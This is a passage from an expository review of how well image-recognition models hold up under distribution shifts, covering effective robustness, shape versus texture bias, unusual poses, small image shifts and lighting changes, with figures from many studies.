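Here x is the in-distribution accuracy, and w and b come from the fit. For example, if w = 1 and b = −ln 2, the shift halves the odds of a correct answer. A network with 75% accuracy has odds of 3 to 1, which become 1.5 to 1, or 60%. At 90%, odds of 9 to 1 become 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. The first network loses 15 points and the second about 8, although both lie exactly on the line and have no effective robustness.

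A training method can raise effective robustness and still make a network worse, by lowering its accuracy both in and out of distribution. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in out-of-distribution accuracy that the method causes. The two measures gave conflicting results on a test made of video frames, where a network is scored on its worst answer among neighbouring frames. Networks trained to withstand tiny, deliberately harmful changes to pixels had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but for ResNet-50, this training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points.

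### How well the line holds

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. In-distribution accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² = 1.00), and nearly as well on ObjectNet (0.95), a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes. Most methods meant to improve robustness left networks on or near the line relating in-distribution accuracy to accuracy under the shift. The main exception was training on much more data, but even that was unreliable. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on a billion Instagram images scored 1.5 points above the line, while one trained on 300 million images from Google scored 0.23 points below it. In the best case, extra data reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

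They also trained networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet. These networks were less accurate but fell on the same line, so more images of the same kind did not add robustness. They suspect that subsampling ImageNet may not show well what happens when a dataset grows far beyond ImageNet's size.

Miller and colleagues extended the work to more than 3,000 models and to satellite images, wildlife cameras and CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten categories). The fits were again close, with an R² of 0.997 for a newly collected CIFAR-10 test set, 0.984 for the satellite images and 0.975 for the renders with altered lighting and textures. Even nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests, which are much older than deep networks, lay on the same line. Longer training moved a model along this line.

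A close fit means that models with equal in-distribution accuracy lose about the same amount under the shift, not that they stay accurate. This suggests that none of the architectures tested has solved the problem.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In Camelyon17, a model has to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that did not contribute to the training set. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new hospital's images. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also broke the pattern. On the wildlife camera images, networks first trained on ImageNet lay on a different line from those trained from scratch.

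### Curves, and lines that slope downwards

*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes a curved relation between a model's accuracies on different subgroups of the data. The curve matters most for models that rely on a shortcut, because a shortcut typically works in one subgroup and fails in another.

The curve is also a problem for a method of estimating out-of-distribution accuracy without labels. When accuracies lie on a line, the rate at which two networks agree with each other usually lies on a line with the same slope and intercept, so an engineer can work out the line from unlabelled images. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that foundation models also follow the accuracy line on ImageNetV2 and on satellite images, but not on Camelyon17. However, networks that share a shortcut agree on the same wrong answers. *Accuracy on the Curve*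 found that agreement is then higher than accuracy, so an engineer who relied on it would overestimate accuracy when the shortcut fails.

The line can even slope downwards, so that networks with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to be less accurate under the shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced this with coloured digits and satellite images in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. For the satellite images, they trained more than 400 networks on data in which the type of object was correlated with the region, and they corrupted each label with a probability of 0.5. The slope was negative among networks trained until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones. It was positive when the labels were clean or when training stopped before the networks had memorised everything.

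The explanation is that a wrong label has nothing to do with what makes the right answer correct, so a network can only fit it by using irrelevant features of that image. In-distribution, the effects of these features mostly cancel out. A shift that moves them all can push many answers over to the wrong side. Sanyal and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier, under a shift that leaves the relevant features alone. Let m be the number of irrelevant features that the classifier uses, with weights between τ and M in size. Let γ measure how strongly the average shift pushes against those weights, let σ bound the random spread of the shift, and let C be the largest margin by which the classifier accepts an image. If C is at most mτγ, an accepted image ends up on the wrong side with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−Γ), where

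Γ = m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²)

With τ = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 2, the bound is 36% for ten irrelevant features and over 99% for fifty. In the experiments, larger noisy datasets led classifiers to use more irrelevant features, so more data raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

Web data rarely has half its labels corrupted, but the result shows that the upward line depends on which models and datasets people test.

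### Models with different training data

Effective robustness assumes that one test set is in-distribution for every model. That was reasonable when nearly everyone trained on ImageNet, but not for CLIP, which was trained on other images and seemed to have far more effective robustness than any ImageNet classifier.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of in-distribution test set can change which models appear more robust. They compared networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC networks appeared more robust when ImageNet was the in-distribution test set, but the ImageNet networks did when that set was drawn from YFCC. A model does worse on a test set that doesn't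 match its training data, which lowers the out-of-distribution accuracy predicted for it and makes its actual accuracy look high by comparison.

Their remedy is to use both test sets and fit a plane instead of a line:

ln[β / (1 − β)] = w₁ ln[x / (1 − x)] + w₂ ln[y / (1 − y)] + b

where x and y are the accuracies on the two in-distribution sets. For networks trained on LAION, a very large collection of captioned images from the web, average effective robustness over four shifted test sets fell from 6.0 points to 0.0. For the YFCC networks it fell from 2.6 to 0.8. The plane also fitted much better. Across the ImageNet and LAION networks, the single line explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-R, and the plane explained 98%.

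The gain did not always vanish. For CLIP models that other researchers had trained on LAION, it fell from 39.8 points to 7.5 on ImageNet-R and from 38.9 to −1.3 on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP is still much better at sketches than an ImageNet classifier. A value of zero means that this advantage is about as large as one would expect from CLIP's accuracy on web images.

Shi and colleagues point out that their method requires knowing what data each model trained on. The companies that make the leading commercial models keep this private, so outsiders can't compute those models' effective robustness in a way that controls for training data.

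### When the test is already in the training set

Web-scale training has also weakened the older tests. ImageNet-C was a shift for networks trained only on clean ImageNet photographs, but the web is full of blurry, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar images. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean only that a model was trained on such images.

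Li and colleagues built a replacement, LAION-C, from six distortions that they thought would be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of a grid with a small photograph of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts blocks of the image sideways and offsets the colour channels.
- Vertical Lines redraws the image as short, bent vertical strokes.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles and stars.
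- Stickers pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

To check that LAION-C's distortions were unusual, Li and colleagues measured the Fréchet inception distance between sets of images, which compares the average and spread of the features that a network computes from each set. The distance to LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C. The distance has no natural unit, so these values support the conclusion that LAION-C is farther from LAION than ImageNet-C is, but little more. Li and colleagues also treat LAION-C's difficulty as evidence that it is out-of-distribution. This evidence is weaker, because a familiar distortion can also be hard if it destroys enough of the picture.

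They partly addressed that worry by training a large vision transformer on the distorted images. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 94% on Vertical Lines and from 45% to 81% on Mosaic, so those images keep enough information for a model to classify most of them. The paper's tables give conflicting results for Geometric Shapes and Stickers, the two distortions that cover up the object.

The full test has 16 broad categories, such as "dog" and "boat", and about 131,000 images at five intensities. Li and colleagues ran 58 models on it. They also brought 19 people into a darkened cabin, showed them each image for 2.5 seconds and gave them 2 seconds to choose a category, for a total of 11,400 trials. These are the average accuracies over the five intensities, with the best of the 18 models that the paper lists individually:

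| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people, who were far ahead a few years earlier. Each person saw only two of the distortions, so "the best person" is the best of about six. Older networks are still far behind, and a ResNet-50 averages 20%. The error consistency between models and people never got much above 0.4, so the models reach their high scores in a different way.

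### Do artificial distortions say anything about real scenes?

Some tests use images that no camera would produce, such as a mosaic of other photographs. The argument for these tests is that they stand in for unexpected inputs, and that a model that stays accurate on many strange inputs is more likely to stay accurate on a new one.

Taori and colleagues found that robustness to one kind of shift was a poor predictor of robustness to another. Among networks that were not trained in the standard way, the correlation between average accuracy on corrupted images and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24. For accuracy on images with pixel changes chosen to cause errors, the correlation was −0.05. Some individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, were better predictors, but training on them did not make networks substantially more robust to the natural shifts.

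The other reason is that distortions like LAION-C's leave the statistics of the scene unchanged. At the highest intensity, the Stickers distortion covers about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models get the answer from the visible background. A boat in the test is still on water, so a model that associates boats with water benefits, though the same association would hurt it in a boatyard. A model can therefore score high on LAION-C while relying heavily on the regularities that a shift in scene statistics would break.

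Corruptions seem to help predict which images a classifier will get wrong when they are photographed with a real camera. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) tested this on images that were displayed on a screen or printed, then photographed again. For each of 44 classifiers, they applied 18 corruptions to every image that the classifier had got right, and ranked the images by the average probability it still gave to the right category. Under mild conditions, the 20% of images with the lowest averages contained 67% of the failures on photographs of a screen and 45% of those on photographs of prints. When the images were ranked by the classifier's confidence in the clean image instead, the lowest 20% contained 58% and 36%.

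The prediction was specific to each image. When the team gave each image the score of another image from the same category, the ranking became little better than chance. The ranking was also close to chance for the harshest print conditions. Because a photograph of a photograph still shows the same scene, this is evidence about cameras and lighting during capture, not about changes in what scenes contain, such as cows appearing on beaches.

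Wei and colleagues argue more broadly that testers should keep the results for each image, not only the totals. An image can stay right, go from right to wrong, go from wrong to right, keep the same wrong answer or get a different wrong answer. The accuracy drop is the share that went wrong minus the share that was corrected. A fall from 80% to 75% over 1,000 images might mean that 50 answers went wrong, or that 150 went wrong and 100 were corrected, which is much less stable. Accuracy also doesn't capture changes in confidence. If a system passes uncertain cases to a person, an image that is still classified correctly can fall below the confidence threshold and need human review.

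### Altered pictures and vision-language models

Saxena and colleagues tested 11 models with openly available weights on two sets of questions whose pictures they had altered. MMBench mostly tests perception, and MMMU-Pro has harder questions that need academic knowledge. The researchers used 49 kinds of alteration, 42 of them at three strengths each, for a total of 133 settings.

They also measured "visual gain", which is accuracy with the picture minus accuracy without it. It averaged 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. A model that hardly uses the picture can't lose much accuracy when the picture gets worse, so a small drop on MMMU-Pro is weak evidence of robustness.

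How bad a picture looked did not reliably predict how much accuracy fell. On MMBench, a strong change in brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while the weakest setting of glass blur, which looks mild, lowered it by 8.1. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from heavy resampling and elastic warping. Saxena and colleagues suggest that these disturb the patches that vision transformers work with, but they did not test that explanation. Glass blur reduced accuracy less at higher strengths than at the lowest one, so the problem may lie in the scale of strengths as well as in the models.

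Small differences in these results may be noise. For speed, the team used a fifth of each question set, which left 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro. They report that corruptions raised the MMMU-Pro score of one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, by an average of about half a point, or roughly three questions.

Turning the pictures upside down lowered scores on MMBench by 10.3 points, inverting their colours by 10.1 and mirroring them by 6.9. Saxena and colleagues take the first drop as a sign that the models have strong expectations about which way up things are. That is probably part of the reason. But the answers are still scored against the original key, and some alterations change the right answer. After mirroring, a cup on the left is on the right, and after a colour inversion a red car is cyan, so a model that described the altered picture correctly would lose marks on such questions.

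## Do recognition models cope with unfamiliar shapes, textures and poses?

In photographs, an elephant's outline and its wrinkled grey skin nearly always appear together, so a network can learn to identify elephants from either one. The training error doesn't show which it uses. That only becomes clear when the network sees something with the outline but not the skin, such as a knitted toy elephant. Pose raises a similar problem, because few photographs show a bus lying on its side.

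### Outline against texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNNs are convolutional networks), separated the two cues with style transfer, a technique that repaints one image in the textures of another. A cat might keep its outline but get elephant skin. From 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, the researchers made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images in 16 categories. A viewer who answers "cat" has gone by shape, and one who answers "elephant" has gone by texture. Any other answer is left out of the score:

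shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People, who saw each image for 300 milliseconds, had a shape bias of 95.9%. Four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet ranged from 17.2% (VGG-16) to 42.9% (AlexNet), with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. All four had correctly classified every object and texture picture used to make the mixtures. The networks also did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, but that result was harder to interpret because they had never trained on such pictures.

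The researchers then made Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%. It was also more accurate than the standard network on most kinds of distorted images, though not on blurred ones. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both collections and then fine-tuning on ImageNet raised accuracy to 76.7%.

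Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether the architecture or the training images caused the bias toward texture. In one test with large letters made up of small copies of another letter, AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so these architectures can learn to use shape.

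Part of the cause was a common training technique. To get more variety out of a photograph, engineers train on random crops, which can be as small as 8% of the picture. A small crop often cuts off the outline but keeps the texture. Cropping from the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. The team got a larger increase by distorting colours, adding blur and noise, using only large crops and training for longer:

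| Network | Shape bias | Cue-conflict images named by shape | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 19.5% | 11.7% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| ResNet-50, all the changes | 62.2% | 38.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The second column of figures shows that the network got better at naming shapes. It was also more accurate on sketches but less accurate on ordinary photographs, where texture is a useful cue.

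### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected that the cue-conflict images favour texture. The borrowed texture covers the background as well as the object, and it includes colours and pieces of outline from its source image. People chose their answers from icons showing object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

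Their own test weakens one cue and measures how much accuracy is left. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shape, meaning edges and small parts. A filter that keeps strong edges smoothed away texture, and a greyscale copy removed colour. Twenty people and twelve networks classified versions of the same 800 photographs. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered photographs:

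| Viewer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Shuffling an image's tiles keeps the texture inside each one, so a network that classified mainly by texture should still perform well. But the basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy on the finer grid. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies on local shape, and that modern training greatly reduces this reliance.

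The evidence that texture matters little is weaker. By the paper's measures, the filter left about half of the texture in place, which may be enough for a network that depends on it. Shuffling also creates false edges where tiles meet, which could themselves cause errors. A ResNet-50 had classified most of the photographs with high confidence, so the test may understate how much accuracy the networks lose on harder pictures.

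The two experiments can both be right, because a network can prefer one cue without needing it. Suppose a network adds up evidence for each category, and the right category wins if its total is above 1. An elephant's outline contributes 2 and its skin contributes 3. This network classifies a cat's outline with elephant skin as an elephant, so its shape bias is 0%. But either cue alone is enough for it to recognize an elephant, even if the skin is smoothed away or the outline is broken up. Another network might get 0.8 from the outline and 0.6 from the skin. It would tend to classify cue-conflict images by shape, but it would fail on ordinary photographs if either cue were removed.

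A cue-conflict test is the better guide when a familiar outline appears with the texture of something else, such as a cat-shaped cushion in zebra print, and a suppression test is better when a cue becomes uninformative, such as when fog hides an animal's fur or a fence breaks up its outline. The older ResNet-50 does badly in both situations.

The visual features a network relies on also depend on its training images. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50s trained on satellite images relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour. Many categories of land, such as fields and housing, look like textures from above.

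### Are cue-conflict images clear enough?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, showed cue-conflict images to people and measured how well their answers agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. When convolutional networks trained on ImageNet could choose from all their categories, they named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. Restricting the answers to a few categories, as most studies do, raised these figures to 20% and 30%.

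Shape bias is a ratio, so it can hide low accuracy. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, as does one that names them in 80% and 20%. A network's shape bias can also rise only because it gets worse at recognising textures.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which has separate images for shape and texture. Ten categories have a distinctive shape (clocks and hourglasses, for instance) and ten have a distinctive texture (strawberries and brain coral). If a model ranks the correct category r-th among all its categories, it gets 1/r for that image, so a second place earns 1/2 and a hundredth place 1/100. The average over the shape images is its shape sensitivity, and the average over the texture images is its texture sensitivity:

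shape preference = shape sensitivity / (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)

On this test, a standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 49%, compared with 77% on the cue-conflict images. Training a model to resist tiny harmful pixel changes greatly raises its shape bias on cue-conflict images, but had no significant effect on preference in this test. The new test has its own weaknesses. Shape and texture are represented by different objects, so a texture preference could mean only that strawberries are easy to recognise. Kim and colleagues also judged the test partly by whether it gave the results they expected for each training method, so those results are not independent evidence that the test works.

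Raising shape bias probably doesn't make a network more accurate. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) found that ImageNet models with more shape bias were less accurate in-distribution, and that shape bias didn't explain accuracy on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. Kim and colleagues also found lower in-distribution accuracy with more shape bias among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, but higher accuracy with more shape bias when they compared different architectures. Networks that their own test measured as more sensitive to both shape and texture were more accurate on ImageNet.

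### Shape bias in larger models

Larger models have moved closer to people on the original test, although the figures come from models released up to early 2024:

| Viewer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 22% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | about 60% |
| Vision-language models, multiple-choice questions | 53–74% |
| Parti, an image generator used as a classifier | 92% |
| Stable Diffusion, used in the same way | 93% |
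| People | 96% |
| Imagen, used in the same way | 99% |

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) found in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* that most of the vision-language models they tested had a higher shape bias than CLIP, even though many of them use CLIP to process images. Changing the wording of the question could move the shape bias between 49% and 72% with little effect on accuracy. The image part of such a model therefore passes on both shape and texture cues, and the language part influences which one determines the answer.

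The figures for image generators come from *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023). All three generators surpassed ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues had described that model as the closest match at the time to people's use of shape and texture in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023).

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested networks on cue-conflict images made from TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Networks trained in the standard way still classified mostly by texture, while those whose training also used language relied more on shape.

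The networks of 2018 were bad at recognizing silhouettes, but newer models have little trouble with them. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes, and 34 were more accurate than the ten people they were compared with. The comparison favors the 15 models that only compute a representation, because the researchers first fitted a simple classifier for them using other silhouettes. The people also saw each silhouette only briefly.

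Only four of the 34 models made mistakes on silhouettes that overlapped with people's as much as people's mistakes overlap with one another's. All four were commercial, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The median for the other 30 was 78% of the human level, so high accuracy on silhouettes doesn't show that a model recognises them the way people do.

### Whole shapes or only pieces?

A model can recognise a silhouette from one part, such as an elephant's trunk. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models also use the arrangement of parts. It uses pairs of pictures, made with an image generator, in which the same 16 square pieces form one animal in one order and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A model that only registers which pieces are present can't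 tell the two pictures apart.

A model scores a point only if it names both animals in a pair. With nine categories, guessing succeeds on 1 pair in 81, or about 1.2%. A model that is right on 88% of single pictures would get about 77% of pairs, if its errors in the two pictures were unrelated. There are 72 pairs. These are some of the scores, next to each model's accuracy on ImageNet:

| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Pairs right |
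|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16) | Images with captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-B/14) | Images alone | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | Images with category labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| BagNet-33 | Images with category labels | 61.3% | 5.5% |

A ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, and the best models came close to human performance. BagNet-33, which can only use patches of the image up to 33 pixels wide, scored near chance. This is evidence that a model can't solve the puzzles from small details where the pieces meet.

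SigLIP and the supervised transformer have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet but very different scores on the puzzles. This gap may be partly due to their training images, because the puzzles look like paintings, which were probably among SigLIP's web images but are mostly absent from ImageNet. It may also reflect how the models were tested, since SigLIP's answers came from comparing the picture with category descriptions and the supervised transformer's came from its ImageNet categories.

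Other evidence in the paper supports the idea that the models process the pictures differently. In ResNet-50's representation, two pictures made of the same pieces remained more alike than two pictures of the same animal through the last layer. In the later layers of EVA-CLIP, a high-scoring model trained on captions, the animal mattered more than the pieces. The team also restricted DINOv2's middle layers. Its score fell sharply when each patch could use information only from patches one or two steps away, but changed little when each patch could use only more distant ones.

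Training on stylised images or against harmful pixel changes raised shape bias a great deal but barely changed the puzzle scores. These methods seem to make a network rely less on texture without making it better at judging how parts fit together. The puzzle score also predicted how far a model relies on the object instead of the background better than shape bias did, with a correlation of 0.76 across 86 models, compared with 0.32 for shape bias.

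People and models that can use the arrangement of an object's parts often don't need it to recognize the object. In the test by Burgert and colleagues, people and CLIP both kept about 96% of their accuracy when photographs were cut into nine tiles and shuffled. A few large pieces are enough to identify most objects, so a model's weakness in judging arrangement may go unnoticed until the pieces themselves are ambiguous.

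Signs of whole-shape processing inside a network may not carry over to its answers. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) studied vision transformers trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Some of their internal components separated figure from background in the Kanizsa triangle, an illusion in which people see a triangle that isn't drawn. Athreya and Malladi found that two networks trained this way, BEiT and MAE, agreed least with people's mistakes on silhouettes.

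### Objects in unusual poses

Turning an object changes its outline, hides some parts and reveals others. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn and colleagues (2019) rendered 3D models of familiar objects in many positions and orientations and tested Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, on the images. The network readily recognised the objects in their usual poses but misclassified them in 97% of possible poses. AlexNet and ResNet-50 also misclassified almost all of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong. About three quarters of those poses also caused errors in an object detector trained on a different set of photographs.

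The 97% is a share of all possible poses, regardless of how likely a camera is to capture them. A car seen from directly underneath counts as much as one seen from the side. The figure is therefore better evidence of what the network had learned about the objects than of how often it would fail on a street.

In *When and how convolutional neural networks generalize to out-of-distribution category–viewpoint combinations*, Madan and colleagues (2022) trained networks to name both an object's category and its viewpoint, leaving out some combinations of the two. With ten categories and ten viewpoints, for example, a training set could include every category and every viewpoint but cover only 20 of the 100 combinations, or it could cover 80. With the number of training images held fixed, networks were substantially more accurate on the unseen combinations when training had covered more of the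 others.

In the networks that did best on unseen combinations of category and viewpoint, some units responded to category regardless of viewpoint, and others did the reverse. Separate networks for recognising category and viewpoint also did better on unseen combinations than one shared network, although sharing helped on familiar combinations. Adding photographs of chairs from the usual angle would therefore help a network less than adding the same number from different angles.

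Much larger models still had trouble with unusual poses in 2024. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka et al., 2024) found that people recognised objects in odd poses very well, while modern image classifiers, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 did not. Gemini 1.5 did well, so the weakness isn't inherent to vision-language models. When people saw the images only briefly, their accuracy fell to the level of the networks, which suggests that recognising an odd pose takes extra processing time. All three commercial models have since had several successors, so these results don't show how well current models perform.

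Most tests of newer vision-language models have rotated the whole picture instead of the object, as Saxena and colleagues did with upside-down pictures. This is an easier test than rotating the object in depth, because the same side of the object stays visible. ObjectNet contains real photographs of objects in odd orientations, but it also varies their surroundings.

### Small shifts of position

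Photographers usually put the subject near the middle and make it fill much of the frame. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2019) examined how this affects convolutional networks and found that moving an image by a single pixel could change a network's answer as often as 30% of the time.

It is surprising that moving an image slightly can change a convolutional network's output, because the network applies the same filters everywhere. The change happens because most such networks also discard values, for example by keeping only every second one. If the image moves by one pixel, the network keeps a different set. ResNet-50 halves the resolution five times in each direction, a total factor of 32. Apart from effects at the image's edges, its final layer is certain to compute the same values only if the image moves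 by a multiple of 32 pixels both across and down, which is true of one shift in 1,024.

Azulay and Weiss found that training on shifted copies of each photograph made networks robust to small shifts only for images that resemble typical training photographs. A network that has learned to ignore small movements of a large, centred dog may still change its prediction when a small dog in a corner moves. Blurring the internal values before discarding some of them, the standard remedy in signal processing, also only partly solved the problem.

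The 30% figure is for convolutional networks of that period. Vision transformers still have the underlying problem, because moving the picture by one pixel changes the contents of every patch. A transformer therefore has to learn from its training images that the object is still the same.

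## What happens when the light changes?

Moving a lamp changes the brightness of nearly every visible part of an object, along with the shadows and highlights, but it doesn't reveal hidden parts the way turning a bus on its side does. Many robustness tests instead brighten or darken a finished photograph on a computer. A network can handle this simpler change well and still fail when the lamp moves.

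### Brightening a picture and moving the lamp

For a matte surface lit by one distant lamp, a good approximation is

brightness = reflectance × cos(angle)

The angle is between the direction the surface faces and the direction of the lamp, and the brightness is zero if the surface faces away. Take an evenly painted box, photographed from the front and slightly above, with a lamp in front of it and 60 degrees above the horizon. If the top and the front fill equal parts of the picture, different changes have these effects:

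| Change | Top of the box | Front of the box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Picture darkened by 40% | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Contrast halved | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Lamp lowered to 30 degrees | 0.50 | 0.87 |

The two edits bring the faces closer in brightness, but the top remains brighter. Lowering the lamp reverses the order. Ordinary brightness and contrast edits to a grey picture can't do that, because they apply the same increasing function to every pixel. A network that had learned to identify boxes by a light top and a dark front would still recognize them after any such edit, but would fail when the lamp was lowered.

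Testing how a change of light affects accuracy properly requires photographs of one scene under different lamps, or rendered scenes in which the experimenter controls the light. The rendered test by Miller and colleagues changed the lighting and the textures together, so it can't show how much of any loss of accuracy came from the light.

### Nine edits and six foundation models

In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied nine edits to finished pictures, including changes in brightness and contrast, JPEG compression, noise and several kinds of blur. They gave the edited images to four CLIP models and two models from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3.

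The researchers first measured how far each edit moves a model's representation of an image. They scaled every representation to length 1 and found the smallest ball that contains those of the original image and its edited versions. The radius of this ball, which they call DivergenceRadius, is 0 if the edits leave the representation unchanged and at most 1. By this measure, CLIP's vision transformers were more stable than its convolutional networks of similar size. DINOv2 was more stable than a CLIP model of the same size and architecture under brightness and contrast edits, but less stable under defocus blur.

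A stable representation is useful only if it still distinguishes objects. Liu and colleagues also retrained a CLIP model so that JPEG compression would move its representations less. When they rewarded only stability, the radius fell to 0.01 and accuracy fell to 0.16%. When they added a penalty for moving away from the original model's representations of unedited images, the radius was 0.06 and accuracy was 68.0%, almost the same as before retraining.

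They measured accuracy for the best classifier from each family. These are some of the results on ImageNet and on Food101, a collection of photographs of 101 dishes, averaged over the strengths of each edit:

| Edit | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 86.6% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| Brightness | 66.3% | 85.7% | 88.4% | 90.8% |
| Contrast | 67.3% | 86.4% | 90.9% | 91.8% |
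| Defocus blur | 60.1% | 82.2% | 81.7% | 87.0% |
| Frost | 61.4% | 83.6% | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Glass blur | 59.0% | 82.9% | 82.9% | 87.3% |

Brightness and contrast edits lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 3.6 points, much less than blur or frost did. The contrast edits were still substantial, removing 30% to 70% of each pixel's difference from the average. The CLIP and DINOv2 models are hard to compare because the CLIP classifier matched images to written category names, while the DINOv2 classifier had learned from labelled examples.

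Across the nine edits, the correlation between the average radius and the loss of accuracy was between 0.89 and 0.94. The match is less exact than the paper's text suggests. The text links the largest radius, under defocus blur, to the largest loss on ImageNet, but CLIP lost more accuracy under glass blur. It also gives DINOv2's loss from frost on Food101 as 3.3 points, but that is the table's figure for brightness, and the loss from frost was 9.1 points.

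### The colour of the light

Lamps also differ in colour. To a first approximation, the red value a camera records is the amount of red in the light multiplied by the share of red the surface reflects, and the same goes for green and blue. Suppose a lamp gives off red, green and blue light in the amounts 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5. White paper that reflects 90% of each colour produces the pixel values 0.90, 0.72 and 0.45. Orange paper that reflects 90%, 72% and 45% produces the same values under a neutral lamp that gives off 1.0 of each colour, so one patch of pixels isn't enough to tell which paper it is.

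Colour constancy is the ability to report a surface's own colour despite the colour of the light. It requires evidence from the rest of the scene. One hand-built method, the grey-world rule, assumes that the surfaces in a scene average out to grey, so it attributes any overall tint to the light and divides each colour channel by its average. This works in a cluttered room but fails on a photograph of a lawn, where the method treats the green of the grass as green light.

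Training a network on images taken under many lamps can favour a rule that corrects for the light over one that reads colours straight from the pixels, but training under a single lamp can't. Benjamin and colleagues shifted all hues in a copy of ImageNet by 90 degrees, but this doesn't test the effect of varied lighting, because the shift was the same in every image.

The greyscale test by Burgert and colleagues showed that naming objects usually requires little colour. But misleading colour may reduce accuracy more than missing colour does. Colour constancy would matter much more for a task such as judging whether fruit is ripe.

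### Do networks learn that light comes from above?

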